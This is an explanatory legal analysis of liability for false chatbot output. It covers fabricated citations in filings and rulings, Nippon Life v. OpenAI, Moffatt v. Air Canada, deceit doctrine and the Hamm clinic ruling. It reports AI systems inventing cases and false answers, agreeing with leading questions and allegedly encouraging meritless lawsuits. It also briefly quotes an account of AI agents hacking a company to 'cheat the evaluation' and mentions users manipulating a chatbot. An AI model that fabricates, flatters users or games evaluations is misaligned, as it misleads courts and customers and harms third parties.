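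Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 116 record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The largest sum, about $110,000, was in an Oregon case where the judge called it a coverup that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported.

We also can't infer from the split whether lawyers are more careful than other people. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* puts unrepresented parties in 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 and in about three-quarters of state cases. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish 2026) cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of these parties' filings. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings from either group are accurate, so nobody can calculate an error rate. People without legal training probably catch fewer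 errors than lawyers do, since they often don't know where to look up a case or how to read one.

Rule 11 also applies to filings signed by self-represented litigants, but judges tend to be more lenient with them. An Australian court found fictitious authorities in a self-represented man's appeal and dismissed it without taking further action. A Mississippi federal court was stricter, and made a self-represented plaintiff pay what Amazon had spent responding to fabricated citations.

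### When the ruling itself contains the error

Judges have also issued rulings that contained false chatbot output. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations, inaccurate descriptions of rulings and a reference to a case that seems never to have existed. Gultekin-Várkonyi discusses the incident under the heading of "confabulation". That same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that named the wrong parties and misquoted a state law, and at first attributed the mistakes to clerical errors. In October, the judges told a US senator that an intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

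No court sanctioned either judge. Rule 11 covers lawyers and parties, while the usual remedies for a bad ruling are correction and appeal. But a lawyer who offered the same explanation would be admitting a breach. Restrepo and colleagues treat a Massachusetts lawyer's attempt to blame interns for fake citations as an example of failed supervision. Here the label does depend on who made the mistake, because an unchecked fake case is treated as misconduct when it comes from a lawyer but as an error to be corrected when it comes from a judge. The distinction is hard to justify by the harm done, since a fake case in a ruling can mislead everyone who later relies on it.

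### Is an invented case a foreseeable engineering risk?

Restrepo and colleagues argue that courts and lawyers should see fabrication as a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, because a language model can switch from sound legal analysis to fabrication at a calculable point.

Their model is a drastic simplification, as they say themselves. It keeps only one attention head, the component that decides how much weight each earlier piece of text gets when a language model chooses the next. All text is of four types: agreed facts (A), correct legal analysis (B), a novel legal question (C) and fabrication (D). Each type is a vector, in effect a pair of numbers:

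A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0), C = (−0.2, −0.2), D = (0.9, 0.5)

At every step, the model takes a weighted average of the text so far, giving more weight to types similar to the latest one. It then takes the dot product of this average with each type's vector and outputs the type with the highest result. The prompt, based on *Mata*, is A, C, C, A. The model repeats the facts for two steps, then gives correct analysis for six. At the next step, fabrication scores 0.477 and correct analysis 0.472, so the model starts to fabricate. A lawyer who checked only the opening paragraphs would find nothing wrong.

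Restrepo and colleagues sensibly warn against spot checks, but their conclusion that novel questions are the main trigger is inconsistent with their own numbers. If we remove both novel questions from the prompt and repeat the calculation, fabrication begins after two correct steps rather than six. The switch to fabrication comes from the vectors they chose. Once most of the text is correct analysis, fabrication scores higher because the first number in its vector is larger (0.9 against 0.8), so a long enough run of correct analysis must end in fabrication. Real models don't behave this way, since not every long answer they produce ends in nonsense.

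The claim about novel questions has better evidence. Bush quotes an observation from *Noland* that AI is more likely to hallucinate when little or no authority exists for what the user wants. This fits Kalai and colleagues' result that models guess where the training text gives them no basis for an answer. A fake citation can therefore be a sign that the lawyer had no real case to cite.

A known error rate is enough to make errors foreseeable, even without a calculable tipping point. Elrod writes that ignorance of the risk, if it ever was an excuse, "is certainly no longer so".

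The argument would therefore change very little about sanctions, and Restrepo and colleagues accept that courts don't need it. It could be more useful to a client suing a lawyer for malpractice, because a lawyer who relied on a foreseeably unreliable tool without checking its output would struggle to deny carelessness.

Suppliers have more to lose, because foreseeability is part of many claims about careless design or missing warnings. Restrepo and colleagues cite a New York court that let such claims about an algorithm's design proceed against ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, but they acknowledge that no doctrine is settled for legal research tools. A supplier would probably answer that lawyers have a professional duty to check citations that they cannot delegate to a machine. That answer is weaker if the supplier also knows that many lawyers don't check.

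### Suing the developer

In one pending case, the insurer Nippon Life is trying to make ChatGPT's developer pay for a user's court filings. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her she had signed away the right. According to Nippon, she uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was "gaslighting" her. It answered yes, so she fired the lawyer and asked the court to reopen the case. The court refused in February 2025.

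She then filed a second lawsuit. According to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, Nippon's complaint alleges that 44 motions and other papers in that suit, plus 14 requests for the court to take notice of a fact, were prepared with ChatGPT. One of these filings cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, a case that Nippon says does not exist.

In March 2026, Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants an order barring OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists three claims: interference with a contract, abuse of process and practicing law without a license. None of them depends on the invented case. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* blames a product with no built-in refusal to give legal advice, and denies that this is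 a hallucination problem. This seems right, at least about the financial harm. Responding to dozens of hopeless filings costs an opponent far more than the few hours of work caused by one fake citation, even if every citation in those filings is genuine.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the suit, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). OpenAI also argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that interference with a contract requires. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, because the company also praises ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice. But the two positions are compatible, because a legal handbook can be helpful without intending anything.

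Nippon's better reply is that it is suing a company, and companies can know and intend things. It alleges that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to behave as it did and knew of Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring. Nippon has also quoted OpenAI's account of an incident in which AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and wrote that they acted to "cheat the evaluation", and a company that describes its models in such human terms can expect opponents to quote them in court.

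The licensing claim needs no such intent. Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who did for Dela Torre what ChatGPT allegedly did would clearly have broken the law. But Nippon relied on a nineteenth-century Illinois statute aimed at unlicensed individuals. It left out a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services, which looks like the more natural choice. As National Law Review notes, the abuse of process claim does not depend on whether a chatbot can practice law. That claim rests on the idea that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings.

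Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* uses two March 2026 verdicts against Meta as a model for the case. One of the juries found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed their platforms. The comparison is imperfect because the people injured in those cases had used the platforms, while Nippon is the opponent of someone who used ChatGPT.

The motion to dismiss was still pending in October 2026. If Nippon wins, a second party would share responsibility for the filings, but Dela Torre would remain responsible because Dela Torre signed them.

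### What courts and bar bodies now require

The basic requirement is to read every cited case and check every quotation. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association says the necessary amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and tells managing lawyers to adopt clear policies on AI. A new state rule quoted by UNC Law Library requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

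Some courts require more, such as the federal court for northern Texas, where a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule under which filers would certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many of the 13 comments it received called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had to file accurate papers, and the court dropped the proposal. The Ninth Circuit has instead used certification as a penalty, requiring it of the firm in *Lnu* for two years. The court also told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose its source.

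There is little evidence that these measures work. Elrod complains that the problem is getting worse despite years of news stories, training courses and judicial warnings. The database is consistent with that complaint but can't prove it, because judges and opponents have also become better at spotting fakes. A fair test would be to check every citation in random samples of briefs from courts with and without a disclosure rule.

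Disclosure and certification requirements also lead judges to look harder at the briefs of honest lawyers, and they may not stop lawyers who don't read the cases they cite, since those lawyers may not read the certificate. Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to check the output. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. Those tools have probably improved since, but in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, one of the best-known.

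Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute and would have prevented the misconduct in *Mata*. It would have caught much less in *Fletcher*, where most of the invented quotations were attributed to real cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT made up. A case database would not reveal invented testimony, so the lawyer has to compare the brief with the trial record.

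### Ana's lawyer

In part (d) of the hypothetical, Ana's lawyer has filed a brief citing a nonexistent case. Suppose he filed it in an American federal court. He breached his duty when he signed the brief, and the penalty depends largely on how he responds when the other side reports that it can't find the case. If he immediately admits that a chatbot wrote the brief and withdraws it, he may receive only a warning or a modest fine, and in New York perhaps no penalty. If he insists that the case is real, or that it came from a reputable database, he risks a finding of bad faith and possibly the loss of his license.

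Sanctions for her lawyer's false citations could also harm Ana by ending her case. A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case after a lawyer filed false citations, and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. If Ana lost her claim over the hospital stay this way, she could sue her lawyer for malpractice, but she would have to show that she would otherwise have recovered something. The developer is neither a party nor a lawyer in her case, so the sanction rules for filings do not apply to it.

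## Misrepresentation: when a customer relies on a chatbot

Nobody takes responsibility for a chatbot's answer to a customer by signing it, as a lawyer does with a brief. If Ana wants her pharmacy to pay for the false answer about her refund, the obvious label is misrepresentation. Young defines this in English law as a false statement by one party or its agent that induces the other party to enter into a contract. Negligent misrepresentation is a false statement made carelessly, and courts sometimes apply this label even where the two sides have no contract.

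### What the customer has to prove

The best-known chatbot case comes from Canada, where a claimant must establish five things:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It was careless in making the statement.
- The customer relied on the statement, and it was reasonable to do so.
- The reliance caused a loss.

A company that took reasonable care and still got something wrong has made a simple error. Under English law, the customer may be able to cancel the contract but has no right to damages. Fraud, which English lawyers call deceit, requires more than carelessness. Whoever made the statement must have known it was false, or not cared whether it was true, and must have meant the customer to act on it.

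A claim for a broken promise usually requires no fault, but the statement must have become a term of the contract. The damages can also differ. Suppose a shop's chatbot describes a used phone as nearly new, and a customer pays 100 euros for it. The phone is worth 70 euros, and a nearly new one would be worth 130. Damages for misrepresentation would be 30 euros, which puts the customer where they would have been without the false statement. Damages for a broken promise would be 60 euros, which puts the customer where they would have been if the statement had been true.

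A claim for negligent misrepresentation is usually made against the deployer. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* explains that liability for economic harm in English law generally depends on a "special relationship", in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. A pharmacy that invites customers to ask its chatbot about refunds fits that description fairly well. The pharmacy wrote its refund policy, which the developer may never have seen. However, a person who did not rely on the chatbot's answer cannot bring this claim. Consumer protection law, which governed a German case from Hamm about false chatbot answers, is less strict about reliance.

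### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where Air Canada excluded requests made after the customer had travelled.

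Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply for it. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

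British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Moffatt had no lawyer and had never used the words "negligent misrepresentation". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, chose that label himself when he decided that a complaint about relying on the chatbot amounted to it.

Rivers had little difficulty with most of the elements. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer. The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's policy. Moffatt had relied on the reply, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay the full fare.

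Rivers gave less support for his finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He cited no evidence about how the airline had built, tested or monitored it. He instead noted that the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. Those are good reasons to think Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, but they have little to do with how careful Air Canada had been. In effect, Rivers inferred carelessness from the false answer, which brings the test close to strict liability. An airline that produced records of its testing might have a stronger defence.

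To work out the damages, Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with what the same flights would have cost at the reduced fare:

| Canadian dollars | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Paid (fare + charges + tax) | 695 + 62.12 + 37.86 = 794.98 | 681 + 67.12 + 97.26 = 845.38 |
| At the reduced fare | 380 + 62.12 + 22.11 = 464.23 | 380 + 67.12 + 58.13 = 505.25 |

Moffatt paid $670.88 more than the reduced fares, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded $650.88 because Rivers got two figures wrong. He put the reduced cost of the outbound flight at $474.23, which is ten dollars too high, and the total paid at $1,630.36, which is ten dollars too low. He also changed Moffatt's own sum, which had been right. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

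Rivers said he was putting Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. He gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described, so a claim for a broken promise would have produced the same sum. The award makes sense as compensation for reliance if a truthful chatbot would have led Moffatt to ask for the reduced fare before flying. But Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have made the trip at full fare, which suggests calculating damages as the price paid minus whatever the flights were worth to Moffatt.

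The decision binds Air Canada but has little weight as precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. In an email to a private law discussion list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal decides cases quickly and informally, and an employee rather than a lawyer represented the airline.

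Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether they protected the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low (2024) replied to Hedley and wondered whether the missing term was an "entire agreement" clause, which typically limits a contract to its written terms. Low also wondered whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer.

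We don't know whether the chatbot ran on a language model, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its technology. Moffatt used it some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it may have displayed a sentence that an employee had written. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools, but this chatbot may have been pre-programmed too.

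### Can the company blame the chatbot?

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Rivers commented that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is his description of the argument, although a BBC report attributed it to the airline.

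Rivers replied that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are routinely liable for what their agents tell customers. The airline may have been thinking of a clause, often found in airline contracts, that no agent, servant or representative may change the contract's terms.

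An American insurer had tried a similar argument half a century earlier, in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), before the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed when he hit and killed a pedestrian at about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October 1969. Later that morning he mailed a check for a new premium and told his local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the check without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. Other State Farm employees learned of the accident within two days, but the company's computer automatically reinstated the policy, effective from 12:01 a.m. on the day of the accident. State Farm took until 18 November to tell Bockhorst that it would not cover him.

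State Farm blamed "the inexorable processes of a computer". The court answered, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The computer had followed its instructions, and the agent had left out the missing information.

That reasoning rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't fully apply to a language model, which can invent a refund policy even if everyone at the company entered the right one. The label also mattered, because Bockhorst could not have won on misrepresentation. The accident happened before the computer issued anything for him to rely on. He won because State Farm had waived, or knowingly given up, its right to refuse cover.

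California has now put the point into a statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by the bill AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that somebody else was partly at fault.

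In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The legislature's analysts expected less of it. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence, and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its own *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), described the defence as theoretical and unlikely to succeed. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, warned that the bill risked creating strict liability, but the Assembly committee replied that the bill left the basis for liability unchanged.

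The bill could have done more about AI behaviour that nobody wanted and no design choice explains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an earlier analysis that described the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that their AI had acted unforeseeably. But TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that it might exclude relevant evidence, and senators amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). Defendants can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, although they can no longer argue that it caused the harm on its own.

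English law may reach the same position without a statute. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm caused by an AI system acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. False answers about refunds are a familiar problem, so that exception would not help a company much.

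AB 316 bars the defence but does not address whose statement a chatbot's answer is, so a Californian customer who sues for misrepresentation still has to show that the company made the statement.

### Who makes a statement that nobody composed?

Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or company. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement therefore works from general principles. A company may be responsible for a chatbot's statements if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, expressly or implicitly represents that the chatbot's statements are correct, or adopts a particular statement.

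In Slaughter and May's example, a business may imply that it has authorized the information and facilities on its website, including any chatbot. A court would then probably treat the chatbot's statements as made by the business or on its behalf. Rivers reached much the same result in a few sentences.

By contrast, someone who passes on information as AI-generated, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy. That would cover a friend who forwards Ana a chatbot's answer, and it might also help a developer that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public. Few people would take ChatGPT's description of an airline's refund policy as a statement by OpenAI, whereas the airline's own chatbot exists almost entirely to give customers information on the airline's behalf.

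Attribution doesn't settle whether the company was careless. The taskforce would look for careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment. An employer is vicariously liable for its staff, meaning it must pay for wrongs they commit at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. But Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a company can't be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because a tool is not a person who can commit a wrong.

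If a sales clerk carelessly misdescribes the refund policy, the customer only has to prove that the clerk was careless. If a chatbot gives the same answer, the customer has to prove that the people responsible for it were careless. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have to pay for the clerk's mistake but not for the chatbot's.

An older English statute may remove much of this difference. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement led the other into a contract must pay damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement. The customer doesn't have to work out which engineer was careless. The company may also struggle to prove that it believed a statement none of its staff had seen. It could argue that it believed its chatbot was generally reliable, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that as enough.

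Rulings on these points could be slow to arrive. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that claims over a chatbot's negligent misstatements may be impractical to litigate, because few people would go to the High Court over a plane ticket.

### Deceit when nobody knew

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that a false chatbot answer can amount to deceit even if no human knew it was false. In a passage that Freshfields quote, it says that whoever built or used the AI must have wanted the falsehood or not cared whether the answer was true, and must also have meant someone to believe it. Slaughter and May add that the person must have known enough about the "parameters" of the statement, unless they were reckless.

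Suppose a retailer instructs its chatbot to tell hesitant customers that an item is nearly sold out, regardless of how many are in stock. The chatbot words each message differently, and nobody at the retailer reads them. The people who wrote the instruction still chose to lie, so a customer who hurried to buy because of the message would have a good claim in deceit.

Recklessness is harder to establish. Every deployer knows that some answers will be false, but a company that tests its chatbot and corrects the errors it finds evidently cares whether the answers are true. The customer has a better case if the company knew about a specific false answer and didn't correct it. Air Canada knew about its chatbot's false answer on bereavement fares by 8 February 2023. If the airline had left it up, a customer who relied on it in March could have argued that the airline no longer believed it.

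Deceit is hard to prove but worth the effort, because English courts do not reduce the damages even if the victim was careless, and a company cannot use its contract terms to escape liability for its own fraud.

### Links, leading questions and absurd offers

Air Canada's best point was that the chatbot's reply included a link to the correct rule. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. English law has long taken a similar view. In *Redgrave v. Hurd* (1881), the buyer of a house and a share in a solicitor's practice could cancel the deal because the seller had overstated the practice's income, even though the buyer could have discovered the truth from papers he had been offered.

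The answer changes if the customer follows the link and reads the page. Someone who has seen two contradictory rules can't reasonably rely on the more generous one without asking which is right. A company that wants this protection could have its chatbot display the text of the policy beside each answer, which would protect it better than a link that many people never open.

Reliance also fails if a user manipulates the chatbot. Someone who orders it to agree with everything and then tells it that all tickets are free does not believe the reply. The situation is different if they use a screenshot of the reply to sell a ticket to somebody else. The taskforce compares this kind of misuse to a stabbing, for which the knife manufacturer is generally not liable because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. Freshfields explain that a developer or deployer could still be liable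 if it failed to prevent misuse that it should have prevented.

An honest customer can also prompt a false answer by asking a leading question, such as "I can claim the discount after my flight, can't I?", which a chatbot that tends to agree with people may confirm. Customers ask shop assistants such questions too, so a leading question alone should not defeat the claim, though it might reduce the award if the customer had reason to doubt the answer. Mishcon de Reya describe the taskforce's example of such a reduction, in which a driver follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards and that another route would avoid them. Enyo Law note that a reduction is less likely for a non-commercial user than for a commercial one, so a travel agent who had asked Moffatt's question might have recovered less than Moffatt did.

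A customer's claim gets weaker as the chatbot's offer gets more generous, because relying on the offer becomes less reasonable. Moffatt's discount was plausible, because Air Canada did offer bereavement fares and $380 was a little over half the ordinary fare. Nobody could reasonably rely on a chatbot that offered the same flight for one dollar. If the airline refused to honour that offer before the customer had paid anything, the customer would also have lost nothing by believing it.

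Such a customer really wants to enforce a promise, as a user in Hangzhou did after a chatbot promised to pay compensation. Contract law can prevent a customer from enforcing an offer that is too good to be true. In *Hartog v. Colin & Shields* (1939), an English seller mistakenly quoted a price for hare skins by the pound instead of by the piece, which made them far cheaper. The buyer could not enforce the bargain because he must have realized the seller had made a mistake.

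### Ana's refund

In part (a), the chatbot tells Ana that her 400-euro medicine is refundable. Suppose English law applies and the pharmacy does not refund medicines. Ana would have little trouble attributing the answer to the pharmacy, which put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, so her claim depends much more on when she asked.

If she asked before buying, and would otherwise have bought a smaller pack or waited, she relied on the answer. She could claim the money she would not have spent, minus the value of any medicine she used. If she needed the whole pack and would have bought it anyway, the false answer cost her nothing.

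If she had already paid when she asked, the chatbot did not induce the purchase. She would have a claim only if she then lost money by relying on the answer, for example by turning down another pharmacy's offer to take the medicine back. She could argue that the pharmacy promised her a refund, but a promise made after the sale usually comes too late to become part of the contract.

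## Deception: false chatbot answers in consumer protection law

Ana's misrepresentation claim depends on what she did after reading the chatbot's answer, so it fails if she would have bought the medicine anyway. Under consumer protection law, the main issue is what the answer would probably lead an ordinary customer to do. The pharmacy can therefore break the law even if Ana loses nothing, and someone else can take the pharmacy to court.

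### When a practice is misleading

A misleading commercial practice is business conduct likely to deceive consumers into a decision they would not otherwise make. In the European Union, the basic rule comes from a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which the member states have written into their own laws. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states' attorneys general enforce similar bans on deceptive practices. The label differs from negligent misrepresentation in several ways:

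| | Negligent misrepresentation | Misleading commercial practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The person who relied on the statement | A regulator or, in many countries, a consumer association |
| Whose reaction counts | That person's | An average consumer's |
| Financial loss | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Carelessness | Necessary | Usually unnecessary for an order to stop |
| Usual result | Damages | An order to stop, a fine or a promise to change |

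The right-hand column describes action on behalf of consumers in general, and an individual consumer who wants compensation usually has to prove more. Since 2022, for example, consumers in Germany have been able to claim damages for misleading practices, but only if the company acted deliberately or carelessly and the practice led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

Authorities have applied consumer protection laws to false answers, to exaggerated claims about a system's accuracy, and to a failure to warn that answers may be wrong. A company can do one of these without the others. If it advertises one error in 100,000 answers and its chatbot makes one in 1,000, it deceives its buyers, although nearly all of them receive true answers. A shop whose chatbot invents a discount has given a false answer, but may never have claimed anything about accuracy.

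### The clinic in Hamm

The main European ruling on a false chatbot answer is case 4 UKl 3/25, which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, Germany, decided on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued Aesthetify, a provider of cosmetic treatments. Aesthetify's managing directors are two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Neither is a *Facharzt*, a doctor who has completed officially recognized specialist training and passed an exam.

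The clinic's website had a chatbot that answered questions and offered appointments. On 3 April 2025 it gave three answers about the directors:

| Question | Answer | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Are they specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery? | Yes | Neither man has this qualification |
| Which specialist title do they have? | Specialist in aesthetic medicine | No such title exists |
| Are they specialists? | Yes, in aesthetic treatments | No such title exists |

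Each answer ended by asking whether the user would like to book an appointment.

The clinic told the court that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own web pages and FAQs. Nobody disputed that these texts were accurate. They included specialist titles for other doctors at the clinic but none for either director. If the clinic's account is right, training the chatbot only on accurate texts did not prevent it from giving false answers.

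A week later, the association sent the clinic a warning letter demanding 260 euros in costs and a signed promise not to repeat the statements, with a penalty for any breach. The clinic switched the chatbot off and had it changed. A new prompt instruction required neutral answers to any question containing the word "Facharzt", and a keyword filter then kept the word out of the chatbot's replies. The clinic admitted that the answers had been false and called them a "regrettable technical oversight", but it did not sign the promise or pay the costs.

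Fixing the chatbot did not end the dispute. In German law, one breach creates a presumption that the company will commit another, and normally only a promise to pay a penalty for any repetition removes that presumption. A company might well hesitate to sign, because it can't fully predict its chatbot's answers. The clinic refused, but it now faces penalties for repetition anyway. The court prohibited it from describing the two men by any of the three titles, and threatened a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each culpable breach. The directors could face up to six months in detention instead of a fine, or if a fine goes unpaid. The clinic also has to pay the 260 euros and the costs of the case.

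### Why the answers counted as the clinic's own

The clinic's main defence was that the chatbot's false answers should not be treated as the clinic's own acts. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided what it would answer. It also relied on the "black box" problem, meaning that nobody could establish whether the false answers came from the wording of the questions, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a mixture of these.

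The judges were willing to assume that the clinic had no control over individual answers. They still treated the answers as the clinic's own conduct, because the clinic ran the chatbot and could set limits on what it answered. Their evidence of this influence was largely that a prompt instruction and a keyword filter had easily stopped the false answers.

On the black box, the judges relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a contract-document generator, a program that assembles a contract from a user's answers to questions. The Federal Court had treated producing these documents as a business act of the company behind the program, even though no human worked on any particular contract. The Hamm judges saw no important legal difference between the generator and the chatbot, because in both cases people had decided to use a program that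 then handled each request automatically.

They acknowledged that humans had written the generator's building blocks in advance, which might not be true of the chatbot's sentences, but thought this did not matter, partly because the chatbot also drew on material it had been given. The comparison is convincing on attribution, because a company that chooses a machine to talk to its customers can hardly treat the result as somebody else's speech. It is much less convincing on whether the clinic could have prevented the error, because a lawyer can read every building block of a contract generator before it goes online, but nobody can read every answer a chatbot might give.

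Inferring control from the repair has a similar weakness. Filtering the word "Facharzt" was easy once the association had pointed out the problem, but that is little evidence of control over false answers that nobody has noticed yet. Nearly every deployer can add a filter afterwards and so would have enough control under this test. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray*, a commentary by a German law firm, says that companies will often learn of a breach only from the faulty answer itself, and advises them to act swiftly when they do.

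The clinic also argued that it could not have foreseen the answers. German law does limit some duties in this way. For instance, the operator of an online marketplace has to take only possible and reasonable steps against sellers who break the law there. The judges held that these rules cover breaches by third parties, and that a chatbot is not a third party. The clinic was liable for its own breach, so its degree of care did not matter. The judges also rejected a comparison with a 2013 ruling on a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, because that case concerned a form of indirect liability that no longer applies in this area of law.

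Liability for the order to stop is therefore strict, meaning that it does not depend on fault. Carelessness can still matter later, because a breach of the order leads to a fine only if it is culpable. A clinic that tests its chatbot and keeps records of the results would be better placed to avoid a fine if the false title reappeared.

The judges added that the clinic would have lost even if foreseeability did matter. People considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, especially after years of media reports about botched treatments. The clinic knew this, because it advertised its other doctors' titles. It should have realized that the chatbot might "hallucinate" an answer about its two best-known doctors, and it could easily have added the safeguards before launch. The judges used the technical word in explaining why the error was foreseeable and did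 not treat it as an excuse.

The judges left open whether a company is also responsible for false answers that users provoke with slanted questions. They thought the three questions were neutral, although the first offered the chatbot a title that it only had to confirm.

DLA Piper reads the judgment, together with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as an early sign that courts will treat chatbot statements like fixed text on a website. However, the Hamm judges gave permission to appeal, and because cases of this type start in a higher regional court, an appeal would go directly to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final in June 2026. An appeal would let the Federal Court decide how far its earlier reasoning about a contract generator extends to software that writes its own sentences.

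### "Everyone knows that AI makes mistakes"

A false statement is a misleading practice only if it is capable of affecting a consumer's decision. The clinic argued that its chatbot's answers could not affect consumers' decisions, because people know that AI makes mistakes and would in any case look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct.

The judges replied that no such general knowledge exists. In their view, many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They added that the clinic would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it had expected customers to distrust it. They did not address the profiles separately.

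The second reply is the stronger one. Companies also install chatbots to save staff time, but if nobody believed the chatbot, customers would phone the clinic to check and it would save very little time. The judges cited no survey or experiment for the psychological claim about trust in machines. But German judges may rely on their own experience of how the public understands a statement if they belong to the public it addresses, and these judges counted themselves among the potential customers of a cosmetic clinic. A court could reasonably reach a different view in a few years if most people have caught a chatbot in a mistake by then.

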